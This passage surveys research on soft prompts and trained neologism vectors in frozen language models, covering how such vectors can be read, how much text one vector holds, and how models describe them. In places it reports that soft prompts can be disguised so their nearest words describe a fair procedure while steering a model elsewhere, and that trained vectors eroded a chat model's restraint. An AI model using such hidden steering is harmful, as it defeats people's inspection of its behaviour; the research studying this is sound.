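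The loss is 1.20 if the model gives the correct label a probability of 30%, and 0.11 if it gives it 90%. The same vectors precede every review, so to work on new reviews they must affect how the model handles the task in general. That effect can be simple, such as restricting the model's answers to the permitted labels.

Lester and colleagues tested the method on Google's T5 models with SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. With 100 vectors, the largest model (11 billion parameters) did as well as when they retrained all its weights, although the vectors contained over 20,000 times fewer numbers than the weights. This model also did well with a single vector, but most of the smaller ones needed more.

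Recent soft prompts can reproduce much of what a model gains from reinforcement learning. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) froze models as they were before reinforcement learning and trained 256 vectors to make the reinforcement-trained version's correct solutions more likely. The vectors recovered at least 90% of the improvement in 22 of 23 settings in maths, coding and agent tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, they raised Qwen3-32B's score from 24.90% to 45.65%, while the reinforcement-trained version scored 44.05%. The researchers reported the best score among the soft prompts they evaluated, which favours the method slightly but can hardly explain a gain of 20 points. The result fits the view of Petrov and colleagues that inserted vectors mostly select or combine abilities a model already has.

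### Reading a soft prompt through its nearest words

The obvious way to interpret a soft prompt is to replace each vector with the token whose embedding is closest. Lester and colleagues looked up the five nearest tokens to each vector and found that they were often closely related, such as "Technology", "technology" and "Technologies". Random vectors did not have such neighbours. Lester and colleagues concluded that the learned vectors were "word-like", although the sequences of nearest tokens made little sense as instructions.

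The vectors' starting points could explain many of these groups. A vector that starts as a copy of the embedding for "technology" already has those neighbours, and may keep them if training doesn't move it far. Lester and colleagues found that when a vector started as the embedding of a class label, that label often remained among its nearest neighbours. But training also seems to have left some trace of the task. Prompts for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, often had "science" and "engineering" as neighbours, and about a fifth of the questions are about nature or science.

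Patel and colleagues report that the words nearest to a soft prompt's vectors are gibberish, and that using those words as the prompt loses the entire gain. In their BoolQ experiment, a soft prompt raised the accuracy of T5-small from 38% to 62%, but this may not mean that the model got better at the task. The two figures add up to 100%, as they would if the model had answered "no" to every question without the prompt and "yes" to every question with it.

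### Prompts whose nearest words describe another task

In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) tested whether the nearest words have to match the task at all. They projected each vector to the token whose embedding has the highest dot product with it. In the toy vocabulary from the first section, the vectors (0.6, 0.4), (6, 4) and (0.9, −0.2) all become token 2. Each token therefore has a region of vectors that project to it.

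They chose a target text in advance and added a term to the loss that keeps the vectors close to it:

ℓ′(*P*) = ℓ(*P*) + γ · (average squared distance between each vector and the embedding of its target token)

With γ at zero, this is ordinary prompt tuning. A larger γ keeps the vectors closer to the target text but reduces accuracy somewhat. The experiments used GPT-2 Large with γ = 0.01 and 62 target texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences. Each search started at the embeddings of its target text. The table gives averages over all the texts.

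| Task | Accuracy, γ = 0 | Accuracy, γ = 0.01 | Word overlap with target text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

One prompt sorted news stories by topic with 89.2% accuracy, though its nearest words spelled out an instruction to combine two facts and write down the conclusion. Another rated film reviews, while its nearest words formed a line of code. The loss in accuracy was smaller in larger models, falling from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest. Very short prompts were harder to disguise, and with four vectors the overlap stayed below 60%.

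Khashabi and colleagues also used correct task descriptions as target texts. Accuracy fell by about 1.5% on average, the same as for irrelevant texts, and they took this as further evidence that soft prompts don't relate to the task. But both kinds of prompt were close to the best accuracy the method could reach, which left little room for a correct description to help.

A few of the examples suggest that the task still affects the nearest words. In a prompt for film reviews, "passive sheep" in the target text became "terrible sheep", and accuracy rose from 51.2% to 53.6%. "Terrible" also appeared in the line of code, and "Category" appeared in a prompt for news topics. These words suit their tasks, although "Messi" and "GoPro" also appeared.

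The researchers deliberately searched for misleading prompts, so the experiment proves that such prompts exist, but not that the words nearest to an ordinary soft prompt are arbitrary. Their existence is still enough to make the nearest words unsafe as evidence about an unfamiliar prompt. Khashabi and colleagues give the example of a company that supplies a soft prompt for ranking job applicants. The words nearest to the prompt could describe a fair procedure even though the prompt discriminates against a minority.

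### Whether the nearest word was ever a fair test

Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023) found, in *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature*, that soft prompts occupy regions of the embedding space distinct from natural language. They inferred that comparing the two directly may be misleading. Even a random vector has a nearest word, so projecting a soft prompt onto its nearest words doesn't show when it is far from all words. They also warned that people could use uninterpretable prompts to manipulate a model.

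Khashabi and colleagues trained soft prompts that lay close to word embeddings and worked almost as well as unconstrained ones. A soft prompt can therefore be effective without lying in a separate region, and where it ends up depends partly on where the search starts. Vectors that lie away from the embeddings can also be meaningful. When Kaplan and colleagues fed a frozen model hidden states that were not rows of the embedding matrix, it could write out the words those states came from.

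The model's first layer multiplies the input vector by learned matrices rather than looking up the nearest word. These matrices can greatly amplify a small displacement in some directions and suppress a larger one in others. In the causal-tracing experiments, a program could have recovered the original word from a noisy vector, but the model could no longer output the correct fact. With a wayward prompt, the model does the task even though the nearest words are irrelevant to it. In both cases, projecting the vector onto the nearest word discards a difference that changes the model's behaviour.

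Comparing trained vectors with image patches can be more informative than comparing them with text tokens. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trained soft prompts for models that take both images and text. When the question left out the name of the object to find, the image patches nearest to the trained vectors showed that object, while the nearest text tokens were still close to the ones the vectors had started from.

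Prompts made of real tokens can also be unreadable. Patel and colleagues searched for such prompts and found that "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" gave a small GPT-2 model 81% accuracy at classifying film reviews. When they also rewarded more natural text, accuracy fell to 71% and the result was still gibberish. Every vector in such a prompt is a word, so the projection is exact, but the words don't explain why the prompt works.

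Nearest-word projection is therefore a fair test of where a vector lies, but not of what it means to the model. Patel and colleagues propose a more relevant check, replacing the vectors with the words and comparing the model's outputs or accuracy. Even a correct description may fail this check. In one maths model, Zhang and colleagues found that their soft prompt closed 86.8% of the gap between the predictions of the frozen model and those of the version trained by reinforcement learning, mainly by making the model check its intermediate results. Written instructions to do the same closed at most 2.1%. Descriptions can preserve more in other settings. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained a model to translate soft prompts into words, and its translations kept 32% of the soft prompts' performance on average.

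*The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) found that soft prompts, unlike written instructions and worked examples, mainly changed how the later layers represented sentences and had little effect on the middle layers. A model can therefore give the same answers with a soft prompt as with an instruction, but process the two differently.

### How much text one vector can hold

A soft prompt for a task has to work on new inputs, but optimisation can also fit a vector to a single text. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, placed one vector in front of a text and trained that vector until the frozen model predicted nearly every token of the text correctly. *Memory Tokens* (2025) does this by adding a new vocabulary item and training only its row of the embedding matrix.

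A simple count limits how much such a vector can hold. With 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, it has 32,768 bits, so there are 2^32,768 possible vectors. A vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows 128,256^*L* texts of length *L*. If every text is to have its own vector, then

*L* ≤ 32,768 / log₂(128,256) = 32,768 / 16.97 ≈ 1,931 tokens

The limit applies to arbitrary texts. A predictable text can be longer, because the model can predict much of it without the vector. To separate the vector's contribution from the model's, Kuratov and colleagues measured how many bits of uncertainty about the text the vector removes. If the model gives the right token a probability of 1/8 without the vector and almost 1 with it, the vector has removed about 3 bits.

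The table shows the longest texts that the models reproduced with at least 99% accuracy. The last column shows the number of bits saved on passages from books, divided by the total number of bits in the vector.

| Model | Books | Random words | Bits saved (books) | Share of the vector's bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 tokens | 65 tokens | 396 | 3.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 tokens | 139 tokens | 793 | 2.4% |
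| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 tokens | 316 tokens | 2,120 | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 tokens | 792 tokens | 4,866 | 7.4% |

Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B both use vectors of 2,048 numbers, but the Llama model could use nearly three times as many bits. Capacity therefore depends on the trained network as well as the size of the vector. Memorisation doesn't explain the results, because the Llama models did equally well on fan fiction published after they were trained. Texts made of random words had to be much shorter, but the number of bits saved was similar, at 4,541 for Llama-3.1-8B. The model can predict much of an ordinary sentence from its beginning, so each token of prose uses less of the vector's capacity than a token of random text.

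More vectors hold more text, in nearly direct proportion. With 16 vectors, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens, or 448 for each vector.

These accuracies come from a test that gives the model the correct text before each token, even if its earlier predictions were wrong. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, repeated the experiment and then let the model write freely. At 1,568 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 99.96% on the original test but only 40.44% when writing freely. One wrong token near the beginning can change everything after it. In other runs, including some on smaller models, the errors were mostly in the first two tokens, and the models reproduced almost none of the text when writing freely.

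Tarasov and colleagues therefore added the text one token at a time and continued only while the model could reproduce all of it. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens this way without a mistake. When they restricted the search to a 256-dimensional part of the space, fitted separately for each text, the average rose to 1,697. A similar change raised the average for SmolLM2-1.7B from 335 to 957. The limits in such experiments therefore come partly from the search. Capacity is far lower with much less searching. *GradMem* (2026), which allows only one or two gradient steps for each text, stored about 32 to 64 tokens in one or two vectors.

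### Writing a whole text in one pass

In those experiments, the model wrote one token at a time and could use what it had already written. In *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) instead had a frozen model predict the whole text in a single pass. They trained two vectors, *e* and *m*, and gave the model the sequence *e*, *m*, *m*, …, *m*. The model had to predict a different token of the text at each position. Llama-3.1-8B produced up to 724 tokens of prose or 512 tokens of random words with at least 99% accuracy.

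With copies of a single vector, the method failed even for short texts. Accuracy was 45% for two tokens, 17% for four and 1% for 256. Mezentsev and Oseledets suggest that the two vectors play different roles, but a more basic reason is that position affects only the attention weights in Llama models. If every input vector is the same, every value vector is too, and their weighted average is the same whatever the weights are. The residual stream is then identical at every position in every layer, so the model predicts the same token everywhere and can get at most one of two different tokens right.

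Adding *e* at the start breaks this symmetry. If a head gives *e* and *m* equal scores, *e* gets 100% of the head's attention at the first position, 50% at the second and 1% at the hundredth. Each position then receives a different mixture, which later layers can turn into a different token. The researchers could share one of the two vectors across 256 texts with almost no loss of accuracy if they took the best of ten searches for each text.

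Many different vectors can produce the same text. Kuratov and colleagues trained vectors from different random starts and found that those for one text were often no more similar than those for different texts. On every straight line they tested between two solutions, the model made errors somewhere. In the one-pass experiments, solutions for the same text lay closer together, but straight lines between them also failed. Mezentsev and Oseledets then trained a curve between each pair:

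φ(*t*) = (1 − *t*)²*p*₁ + 2*t*(1 − *t*)*c* + *t*²*p*₂, with *t* from 0 to 1

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two solutions, and *c* is a point that gradient descent adjusts to keep the text correct along the whole curve. Such curves connected the solutions and were at most 1.2 times as long as the straight line. The tested solutions therefore belong to a connected region, but the region is not convex, so a point halfway between two solutions may lie outside it. If the average of two vectors fails, that is therefore weak evidence that the vectors do different things. This also applies to the averaged pseudowords of Karidi and colleagues, which worked poorly in new sentences.

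### Reproducing a text without being able to use it

Capacity experiments are strong evidence that the vector controls the model's output. A default answer can't account for 792 tokens of random words in the right order, so the model must be using information from the vector. But random words have no overall meaning to understand, and the vector stores nearly as many bits of them as of a novel, so reproducing a text is not evidence that the model has understood it.

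Mezentsev and Oseledets found signs that the vectors encode more than a list of tokens. They had a model write several continuations of the same passage and trained vectors to reproduce each one. Vectors for continuations of the same passage were closer together than vectors for texts from different passages, even when the texts themselves were equally dissimilar. The vectors seem to contain some information about what might have come before the text, though this doesn't show that the model could answer questions about it.

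Tarasov and colleagues tested whether a model can still do other tasks with such a vector in its input. They put the vector in front of multiple-choice questions and left the original text in place, so the model had all the information it normally would. Accuracy still fell moderately, and the model failed almost completely when it had to write its answers. They call the vector's effect "brittle steering".

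The vector received 20% to 60% of the attention mass in the middle layers, and its attention mass was highest in the late layers. Blocking attention to it in the early layers restored the model's abilities, while blocking it in the late layers made little difference. High attention mass on an inserted vector therefore does not by itself show that the attention causes the vector's effect.

The training objective may explain much of the failure. Gradient descent optimised the vector only to make the model recite one text, with no penalty for disrupting the model's other abilities. The test shows that the vector interferes with other tasks, but the vector may still contain usable information about the text. Training a vector both to reproduce a text and to help the model answer questions about it would better test whether one vector can do both.

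### Soft prompts as a measure of how accessible a behaviour is

When evaluators test what a model can do, a prompt may fail only because they chose the wrong words. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025) proposes finding the prompt by gradient descent. The "conditional distance" of a behaviour is the smallest number of trained vectors that brings the loss below a chosen threshold. Where no threshold is obvious, Nordby looks for the point at which adding vectors stops helping.

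The table gives the loss for Pythia-160M with different numbers of vectors. For the last two tasks, a small trained network produced the vectors from extra information, such as the chess players' ratings.

| Task | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a one-token string | 23.5 | 0.177 | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat a nine-token string | 16.3 | 4.04 | 1.92 | 0.370 | 0.004 |
| Predict the token eight places ahead | 22.1 | 10.9 | 10.3 | 9.41 | 8.51 |
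| Find a path on a small grid | 3.80 | 1.08 | 0.673 | 0.593 | 0.611 |
| Predict chess moves | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.01 |

Repetition is easy to elicit, but chess improved slowly up to 1,024 vectors, where the loss was 0.91 and the model still struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suggests that the vectors were combining fragments of other abilities to imitate the format of the moves, and that the model may have no real ability to play.

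The loss can also fall because the vectors push the model towards a default answer. In the third task, a model that gave every token in Pythia's vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of 10.8. One vector therefore improved the model from confidently wrong to about as good as a blind guess. Nordby notes that the further gains may come from favouring common tokens, which doesn't require looking ahead.

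The capacity experiments show another problem with conditional distance. One vector can make Llama-3.1-8B reproduce hundreds of tokens of random words almost without error, so even a text the model would otherwise be unlikely to write can have a conditional distance of 1. The measure is informative only for behaviours that must adapt to new inputs, and even then a single vector may supply thousands of bits.

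A short distance also doesn't mean that a user could get the behaviour by typing. Text is a special case of vector input, so the best soft prompt is at least as effective as the best text with the same number of tokens, and it can be much more effective. This makes soft prompts useful for cautiously evaluating what any prompt might elicit. For example, Nordby trained 64 vectors to make a chat model predict ordinary web text as its base model does. The vectors removed most of the difference in loss between the two models, and in some samples the chat model became more willing to engage in questionable behaviour.

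Failure to elicit a behaviour is harder to interpret, because the search may have missed a prompt that works. Most of Nordby's runs stopped before the loss had settled, and on the grid task 64 vectors did worse than 16, although a longer prompt should be able to do at least as well. A better search might elicit the behaviour with fewer vectors. Tarasov and colleagues improved the search and nearly tripled the length of text that SmolLM2 could reproduce, without changing the model.

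## Asking a model what a trained vector means

The words nearest to a trained vector are a poor guide to what it means to a model. Researchers can also put the vector in a question and ask the model to describe it, as Watkins did with random points. They can then check the description against the behaviour they trained the vector to produce, which isn't possible with a random point.

### New words for a frozen model

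Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argued in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and language models have different concepts and need new words to communicate them. Their method adds a new item, which they call a neologism, to the vocabulary and trains only its embedding, using ordinary sentences that contain it. A soft prompt usually precedes every input, but a user can put a neologism wherever a word would fit, or leave it out and use the original model unchanged.

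Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues ran a larger test later the same year in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). They used Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small chat model from Google, and seven simple concepts, such as flattering the user or answering in one sentence. For each concept, a stronger model wrote three answers to each of 700 questions, which gave 2,100 training examples. Each prompt ended with "Give me a ★ answer", where ★ stands for the new vector. Training changed only this vector, which started as a copy of the embedding of "accurate" or "single".

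The loss compares the wanted answer with the model's default answer. Let Δ_w be the increase in the log-probability of the wanted answer since training began, and Δ_d the same quantity for the default answer. With σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) and a constant β, the loss is

loss = −log σ(β(Δ_w − Δ_d)) − log σ(βΔ_w)

The first term falls as the wanted answer becomes more likely relative to the default one. Training could lower this term by making both answers less likely, as long as the default's likelihood fell more, so the second term discourages this.

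Hewitt and colleagues measured success by how much of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training answers the vector closed. For instance, a judge model rated Gemma's normal answers 1.6 out of 10 for flattery and the training answers 8.5. With the neologism, Gemma scored 8.7, closing 103% of the gap. The table also gives results for replacing each neologism with Gemma's own descriptions of it.

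| Concept | First synonym | Best synonym | Long description | Neologism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 86% | 86% | 98% | 98% |
| Short text | 36% | 58% | 110% | 105% |
| Refusal | 23% | 44% | 76% | 95% |
| Flattery | 17% | 33% | 100% | 103% |
| Wrong answers | 13% | 24% | 127% | 103% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 2% | 5% | 32% | 103% |
| Long text | −1% | 24% | 39% | 36% |
| Average | 25% | 39% | 83% | 92% |

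Training sometimes made the new vectors unusually long. Normalisation may contribute to this. If a vector's length hardly affects the output, each gradient descent step is nearly at right angles to the vector. By Pythagoras's theorem, a step at right angles to a vector makes it longer. A step of 0.1 takes a vector of length 1 to about 1.005, and these increases add up over many steps.

To limit the growth in vector length, Hewitt and colleagues tried adding a penalty of 0.1 × max(length − 1, 0) to the loss, which is 0.2 for a vector of length 3. They tested this on vectors trained with a variety of sentences instead of one. The penalty raised the average on the original test from 94% to 106% for five of the concepts, but lowered the average on prompts that combined two neologisms from 76% to 54%.

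### The word "lack" and plug-in evaluation

The check on Gemma's descriptions grew out of an informal experiment. When asked for ten synonyms of the single-sentence neologism, Gemma wrote that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed synonyms including "no", "absence" and "lack". The etymology was invented, and none of these synonyms obviously means a short answer.

Hewitt and colleagues replaced the neologism with "lack" and asked Gemma questions followed by "Give me a lack answer". One reply, a recipe for tiramisu, was "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The average reply shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the training answers' average of 1.2.

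They call this kind of test plug-in evaluation. It replaces the vector with the model's description of it and measures whether the behaviour stays the same. They call a word like "lack" a machine-only synonym, because it works even though people would not expect it to.

The word "lack" also shortened replies from Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger Google model, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Gemini had never received the neologism, so this result is evidence about the word and not about Gemma's ability to interpret the vector. The two models may have learned similar associations from similar text. People might share those associations, since a "lack answer" could suggest an answer with something missing, but Hewitt and colleagues report no test with people.

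They also don't report testing unrelated words, which would show how often an arbitrary word shortens Gemma's replies. Among the other synonyms, "record" left the average at 42.8 sentences and "citation" only lowered it to 37.1, so an odd request does not always produce a short reply. But "text" lowered it to 17.7, almost as far as "lack", and it seems no closer in meaning to a single sentence.

### Synonyms that describe the starting word

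Several of the synonyms fit the vector's starting point better than its training. The neologism for frequent use of "like" started as the embedding of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". None closed more than 5% of the gap. The neologism for short text started as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. "Exact" closed 36% of the gap, only a modest improvement on the 27% for "accurate". In one reply about the single-sentence neologism, Gemma introduced its example as an "accurate" answer.

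These synonyms contain information about the vector, because nothing else in the prompt suggests "solitary" or "exact". Gemma apparently used what was left of the original embedding and missed most of what training added.

The long-text neologism, which also started as "accurate", is a clear exception. Gemma described it as "detailed", "extensive" and "lengthy". These are good synonyms, but in the plug-in evaluation they closed only −6%, 11% and 13% of the gap. Gemma's answers already averaged 778 words, and asking for a lengthy answer raised the average to just 875. A correct description can therefore fail the test because its words work poorly as an instruction.

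The 25% average for first synonyms also depends heavily on one case. "Statement" closed 86% of the gap for single sentences, while the first synonyms for the other six concepts averaged 15%.

Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, repeated the method on Mistral 7B, starting from the embedding of "general". One neologism stood for answers under 50 words and closed 95.5% of the gap, while the other stood for answers suited to schoolchildren and closed 69.2%. Mistral's synonyms included "brief" and "succinct" for the first, and "childlike" and "simple" for the second. None of these repeats the meaning of "general", so they are better evidence that a model can put the trained concept into words.

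When asked to describe the child-friendly answers, Mistral also invented the words "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily", and explained the second as making things simple and easy to understand. Park and colleagues suspect that the model was trying to write the neologism itself, which had rarely appeared in answers during training. Hewitt and colleagues had blocked the model from writing neologisms, so this could not happen in their experiments.

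### What the longer descriptions contain

To get fuller descriptions, Hewitt and colleagues gave Gemma a twelve-question questionnaire. They asked for synonyms, a description of ★ responses, the tone it would use, and an instruction that would cause the same behaviour. Every question also contained "Give me a ★ answer", and the researchers fixed the opening words of each reply. Gemini-2.5-Flash then condensed the replies into one instruction, which replaced the neologism in the plug-in evaluation.

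Some of Gemma's replies were accurate. They described single-sentence answers as "complete, self-contained sentences expressed in exactly one sentence", and wrong answers as showing "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

Gemma's replies about flattery were stranger. Asked three times what such responses were like, Gemma called them robotic and overly formal in one reply and clever and playful in the other two, and never mentioned compliments. Yet its replies were full of praise for the user's curiosity, intellect and sharp wit. Gemini's summary began with an instruction to compliment the user warmly, and it closed 100% of the gap. Gemini may have drawn partly on Gemma's self-description, since Gemma mentioned "playful admiration" in a reply about its tone, but it could have inferred the rest from how Gemma wrote.

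Hewitt and colleagues themselves raise this possibility for the "like" neologism. Gemma used "like" in nearly every clause while describing those answers as focused on individual elements. Gemini's summary mentioned the habit but closed only 32% of the gap. The 83% average for long descriptions therefore measures how much a capable reader can learn from Gemma's replies, including from the behaviour they show.

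A description can also score highly without matching the trained behaviour. The training data for wrong answers contained factual mistakes and fatal flaws, but Gemini's description was an instruction to write random words or strings of characters and to avoid complete sentences. The judge rated the resulting answers 9.3 out of 10 for wrongness, compared with 7.6 for the training answers, so the description closed 127% of the gap even though it caused a different behaviour.

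### Recognising a concept without being able to define it

A model might also use a vector correctly and still describe it badly. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) tested neologisms for unwanted behaviours as part of a method for making models safer. A pilot study on Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B checked whether a neologism, written ★, worked as a name for its concept. The researchers gave the model answers with and without the behaviour and asked whether an answer contained ★, or which of two answers contained more of it.

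Neologisms trained only in requests like "Give me a ★ answer" failed this test in 11 of 12 combinations of model, concept and loss. Those trained on questions about the concept passed in nearly every run. Training with that request, which worked well for controlling Gemma, was therefore not enough to make a vector work as a name in these models. The study did not measure how strongly the failed neologisms controlled behaviour, so it doesn't show that a vector can control behaviour well but fail as a name.

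Africa and Holmes then used the better training method on three models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. For most concepts, including reckless sports advice, the models recognised and compared examples with 93% to 100% accuracy. But when asked for a one-word meaning of the sports neologism, they gave these answers most often in 90 attempts each:

| Model | Most frequent answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | imbalance (24), slight (6), risky (4), wrong (4), careless (3), negligence (3) |
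| Gemma-4-31B | understand (30), lied (19), succeed (14), lie (4), occurred (3) |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | entity (20), object (16), thing (8), unknown (7), meta (6) |

Qwen's answers were partly right, and Gemma's had nothing to do with danger. OLMo's answers fit "thing", the word whose embedding was the neologism's starting point, and OLMo's trained vector was still close to that embedding (cosine similarity 0.77). All three models could use their vectors to tell reckless answers from sensible ones, so the vectors held information about the concept that the definitions mostly left out. However, the test covered only one word, and the models had been trained to recognise examples of the concept, not to define it in English.

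A bad description is therefore weak evidence that a vector means nothing to the model. A vector's effect also depends on how it is used. When Africa and Holmes used the neologism as the whole system prompt, it made Qwen only slightly more likely to give reckless answers and had no such effect on Gemma.

### Drawing descriptions from soft prompts

Ordinary soft prompts are harder to ask about, because they have no place in a sentence. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, got around this with a method called InSPEcT, a version of Patchscopes:

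1. Run the soft prompt through the frozen model and save its hidden states at a chosen layer.
2. Write a second prompt that describes several other classification tasks and lists their labels. End it with a row of placeholder tokens, one for each vector in the soft prompt.
3. While the model processes the second prompt, overwrite the placeholders' hidden states at a chosen layer with the saved ones, and let the model continue the text.

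If the model treats the copied states as another task description, it should write a description of the task in words. For a soft prompt used to sort subjective sentences from objective ones, Llama 2 wrote "subjective opinion or objective fact?"

Ramati and colleagues trained 12 soft prompts for each task and saved copies during training. They scored each description by how many of the task's labels it named and how many words it shared with reference descriptions. Both scores rose with the soft prompt's accuracy on its task, and the best descriptions named every label. Longer soft prompts also gave better descriptions.

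This fits the idea that the model identifies the task from the vectors, but there is a simpler explanation. Training the soft prompt makes the model more likely to write "positive" or "negative" after a film review. It could also make the model more likely to use those words in a description, and this effect would grow stronger as the soft prompt improved.

Their second experiment is harder to explain this way. It used SNLI, a dataset in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. SNLI contains accidental shortcuts, such as words that occur more often with one label. Ramati and colleagues asked the model which features the soft prompt used for each label. As training went on, words associated with the shortcuts appeared more often in the replies, while common words and randomly chosen ones appeared slightly less often.

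They then compared the replies with the model's predictions. If the second sentence follows from the first in 65% of the examples containing "outside", but the model predicts this in 70% of them, the bias for that word is 5 percentage points. The model's predictions were generally biased towards the matching label when a shortcut word appeared in the reply, and the bias was close to zero on average when none did. The replies thus contained information about individual soft prompts that a description of the task would not. The evidence is a correlation, since nobody removed a shortcut from a soft prompt and checked whether the word disappeared from the reply.

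InSPEcT also depends heavily on which pair of layers is used. A 32-layer model has 1,024 possible pairs, and Kongsomjit and colleagues found that most of them gave nonsense. Even with the best pair, one description of a question-sorting task included the claim that the final answer was 6. On a varied set of tasks, InSPEcT's descriptions kept 13% of the soft prompts' performance when used as prompts, compared with 32% for descriptions from Kongsomjit and colleagues' trained translator. The translator's descriptions performed nearly as well as the tasks' original written instructions. Its low percentage may therefore reflect the limits of written instructions more than the quality of the translation, as with "lengthy" in the plug-in evaluation.

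A model can also answer a direct question by describing what the vector was before training. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, a model for images and text usually described a trained vector as the space character it had started from. The researchers also tried an indirect method. They had the model describe the objects in images with the trained vectors in its input, then condensed the descriptions into a written prompt for finding objects. This prompt scored 12.5 on a measure of detection accuracy, but the same procedure without the trained vectors scored 12.2, so the vectors contributed only 0.3. Without this control, the score of 12.5 would have looked like evidence that the method had successfully read the vectors.

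### Training a soft prompt inside a sentence

A neologism can be part of a sentence from the start of its training. In *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable*, Maher (2026) did the same with soft prompts of four vectors each, trained to make Gemma 3 4B behave as it does after an instruction such as "Be concise." Maher placed some soft prompts before the user's message, as is usual, and others inside short sentences that varied during training, including "Be ★.", "Act ★." and "You should ★." Maher calls the second kind contextualized.

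Both kinds reproduced the concise behaviour almost perfectly, removing 97% and 99% of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's normal predictions and the target. But when Maher asked the model what the instruction meant, its answers were much more accurate for the contextualized vectors. Every listed answer for those was right, including "Be concise." The answers for the prepended vectors included "Rewrite." and a garbled sentence about summarising the initial instruction in a concise way.

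The same happened with an instruction to respond in Spanish. With the prepended vectors, the model wrote its descriptions in Spanish, and the parts Maher quotes don't state the instruction. With the contextualized vectors, it wrote "Please respond in Spanish" in English.

Maher looked for the cause with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a vector *x* from inside a language model as a weighted sum of learned directions, called features:

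*x* ≈ *z*₁*f*₁ + *z*₂*f*₂ + *z*₃*f*₃ + …

Training keeps most of the weights *z* at zero, so each vector uses only a few features. Researchers label a feature by the texts that activate it, such as texts about brevity. The reconstruction error is the part of the vector that the sum fails to reproduce. The autoencoder learned its features from ordinary text, so a large error suggests that the vector is unlike those that ordinary text produces at that layer.

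At layer 17, in the middle of the network, the prepended vectors for "Be concise" had an error about 50 times that of random tokens. The contextualized vectors had an error closer to that of random tokens. Maher then counted how many of the features active for the target were also active for each soft prompt.

| Target | Active for the target | Shared, prepended | Shared, contextualized |
|---|---|---|---|
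| Be concise | 532 | 5 | 36 |
| Respond in Spanish | 210 | 10 | 27 |
| Literary style | 3,579 | 21 | 73 |

For "Be concise", the 36 shared features included ones for brevity and short answers, while the 5 were mostly for anomalies and noise. The labels are stronger evidence than the counts, since even 36 is only 7% of 532. For the literary style, the prepended vectors activated only 21 features, all shared with the target. The contextualized vectors activated 92 features and shared 73 with the target. They shared more mainly because they activated more features.

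The literary target came from activation steering, with no written instruction behind it. Prepended vectors removed 76% of the divergence, and contextualized vectors removed 66%. The model described the contextualized vectors as "Emulate J.G. Ballard." and also as "Be like a Bijagalese windjammer", which refers to nothing real. Maher takes these to describe different sides of a complex style. It is hard to tell whether the descriptions are right without an original instruction to compare them with, and Maher reports no plug-in evaluation.

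Maher calls the evidence preliminary. It comes from one small model and three targets, with two to four sample descriptions for each kind of vector. A companion piece, *Interpretable soft prompt tuning via self-verbalization* (2026), mentions a fourth target, wrong answers, but gives no figures.

### Why the sentence might matter

A prepended soft prompt only has to change what the model writes next, and it can do this by pushing every later position in some direction, without giving the model anything to refer to. In "Be ★.", ordinary words already signal an instruction, and the vector only has to supply its content. The first layers also process the vector next to words they have often processed in such sentences. The sentence around the vector changes from one training step to the next, so a vector that worked only with "Be" would do badly with "You should". In Maher's data, a feature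 that responds to verbs in commands was active for the contextualized vectors with both kinds of target.

Maher suggests that framing also explains why models can describe neologisms. In Africa and Holmes's pilot study, neologisms trained in a request frame usually failed as names, which is evidence against framing being the whole explanation. But they tested this by having a model sort examples, which is different from having it describe an instruction. Maher also used more varied frames and simpler concepts. Training some soft prompts in one fixed frame and others in meaningless frames would help show which part of the method matters.

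### Describing the vector or describing the behaviour

A vector that changes how a model writes also affects the descriptions the model writes. A correct description of the vector might therefore come from the behaviour the vector causes, without the model interpreting the vector as an instruction.

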